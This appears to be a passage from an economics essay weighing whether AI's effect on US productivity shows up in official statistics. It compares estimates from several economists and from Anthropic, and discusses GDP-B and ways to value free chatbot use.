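Revisions to productivity statistics make small effects of AI hard to detect. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. Largely as a result, average labour productivity growth over the business cycle was revised from 2.0% to 2.2%. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI would add only about 0.1 points a year to labour productivity growth, while Bick, Blandin and Deming's implies about 0.5 points over the two years it covers. Statistics that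 can change by 0.2 points when hours are revised aren't reliable enough to distinguish between these two estimates.

The 1.8 points a year that Anthropic estimates would be easier to detect. If AI had already added that much, everything else would have added only 0.3 points in the past year, which is implausible. But Anthropic's figure is an average for a decade in which adoption is still growing, so it could still prove right.

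Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity so far appears small, and that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter is weak evidence against their conclusions. They still expect large effects eventually.

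The best official evidence on the other side comes from comparing industries. Highfill and Samuels found that productivity grew faster after 2021 in the industries that used AI most, such as information and professional services. Their second paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), found that prices in those industries rose by 2.3% a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 5.6% elsewhere. This is the pattern to expect if AI were cutting costs and competition were leading firms to pass the savings on to customers.

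AI probably didn't cause much of this. Only about 5% of firms in the surveys had used or tested AI in 2022. The industries that used it least include farming, mining and construction, where costs and prices swung sharply after the pandemic for unrelated reasons. When the researchers changed the date at which they classified industries, the productivity result weakened, though the price result held up. They make no claim about cause. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives still perceive larger gains than measurement shows.

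### GDP-B and the value of free goods

GDP would leave out free chatbots even if prices and investment were measured perfectly. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues proposed a measure called GDP-B, which adds the yearly change in consumer surplus from new and free goods to real GDP growth. They calculated that including Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth.

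By the same approach, AI would have made GDP-B grow about 0.2 points faster than GDP between July 2025 and July 2026. Survey estimates put the growth in Americans' surplus from AI over that year at $67 billion, or about 0.2% of US GDP. If the surplus stopped growing, AI would add nothing to GDP-B growth, however much people valued it.

One objection is that the surveys are too imprecise for official statistics. If people overstate the value of AI fivefold, the 0.2 points shrink to 0.04, and GDP already includes part of that as income from work.

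GDP leaves out consumer surplus on all goods, not just free ones. Someone with diabetes would pay far more for insulin than it costs, and GDP doesn't count that surplus either. Adding the surplus for chatbots but not for insulin would overstate the importance of the digital economy. If it were added for everything, the total would be enormous and would depend mostly on how people answered questions about going without water or food.

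GDP also has uses that a measure of well-being can't serve. Finance ministries use it to forecast tax receipts, for example, and the satisfaction a person gets from a well-explained theorem doesn't give them money to pay tax. GDP-B is therefore intended to supplement GDP.

A more cautious option would be to value free AI at what it costs to provide, as national accounts do for state schools. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates take this approach, starting from the computing that AI uses and so including free answers. It would understate the value to users whenever a cheap answer saved someone an afternoon. It would avoid asking people hypothetical questions but require figures for the cost of free use, which Anthropic, for one, doesn't publish.
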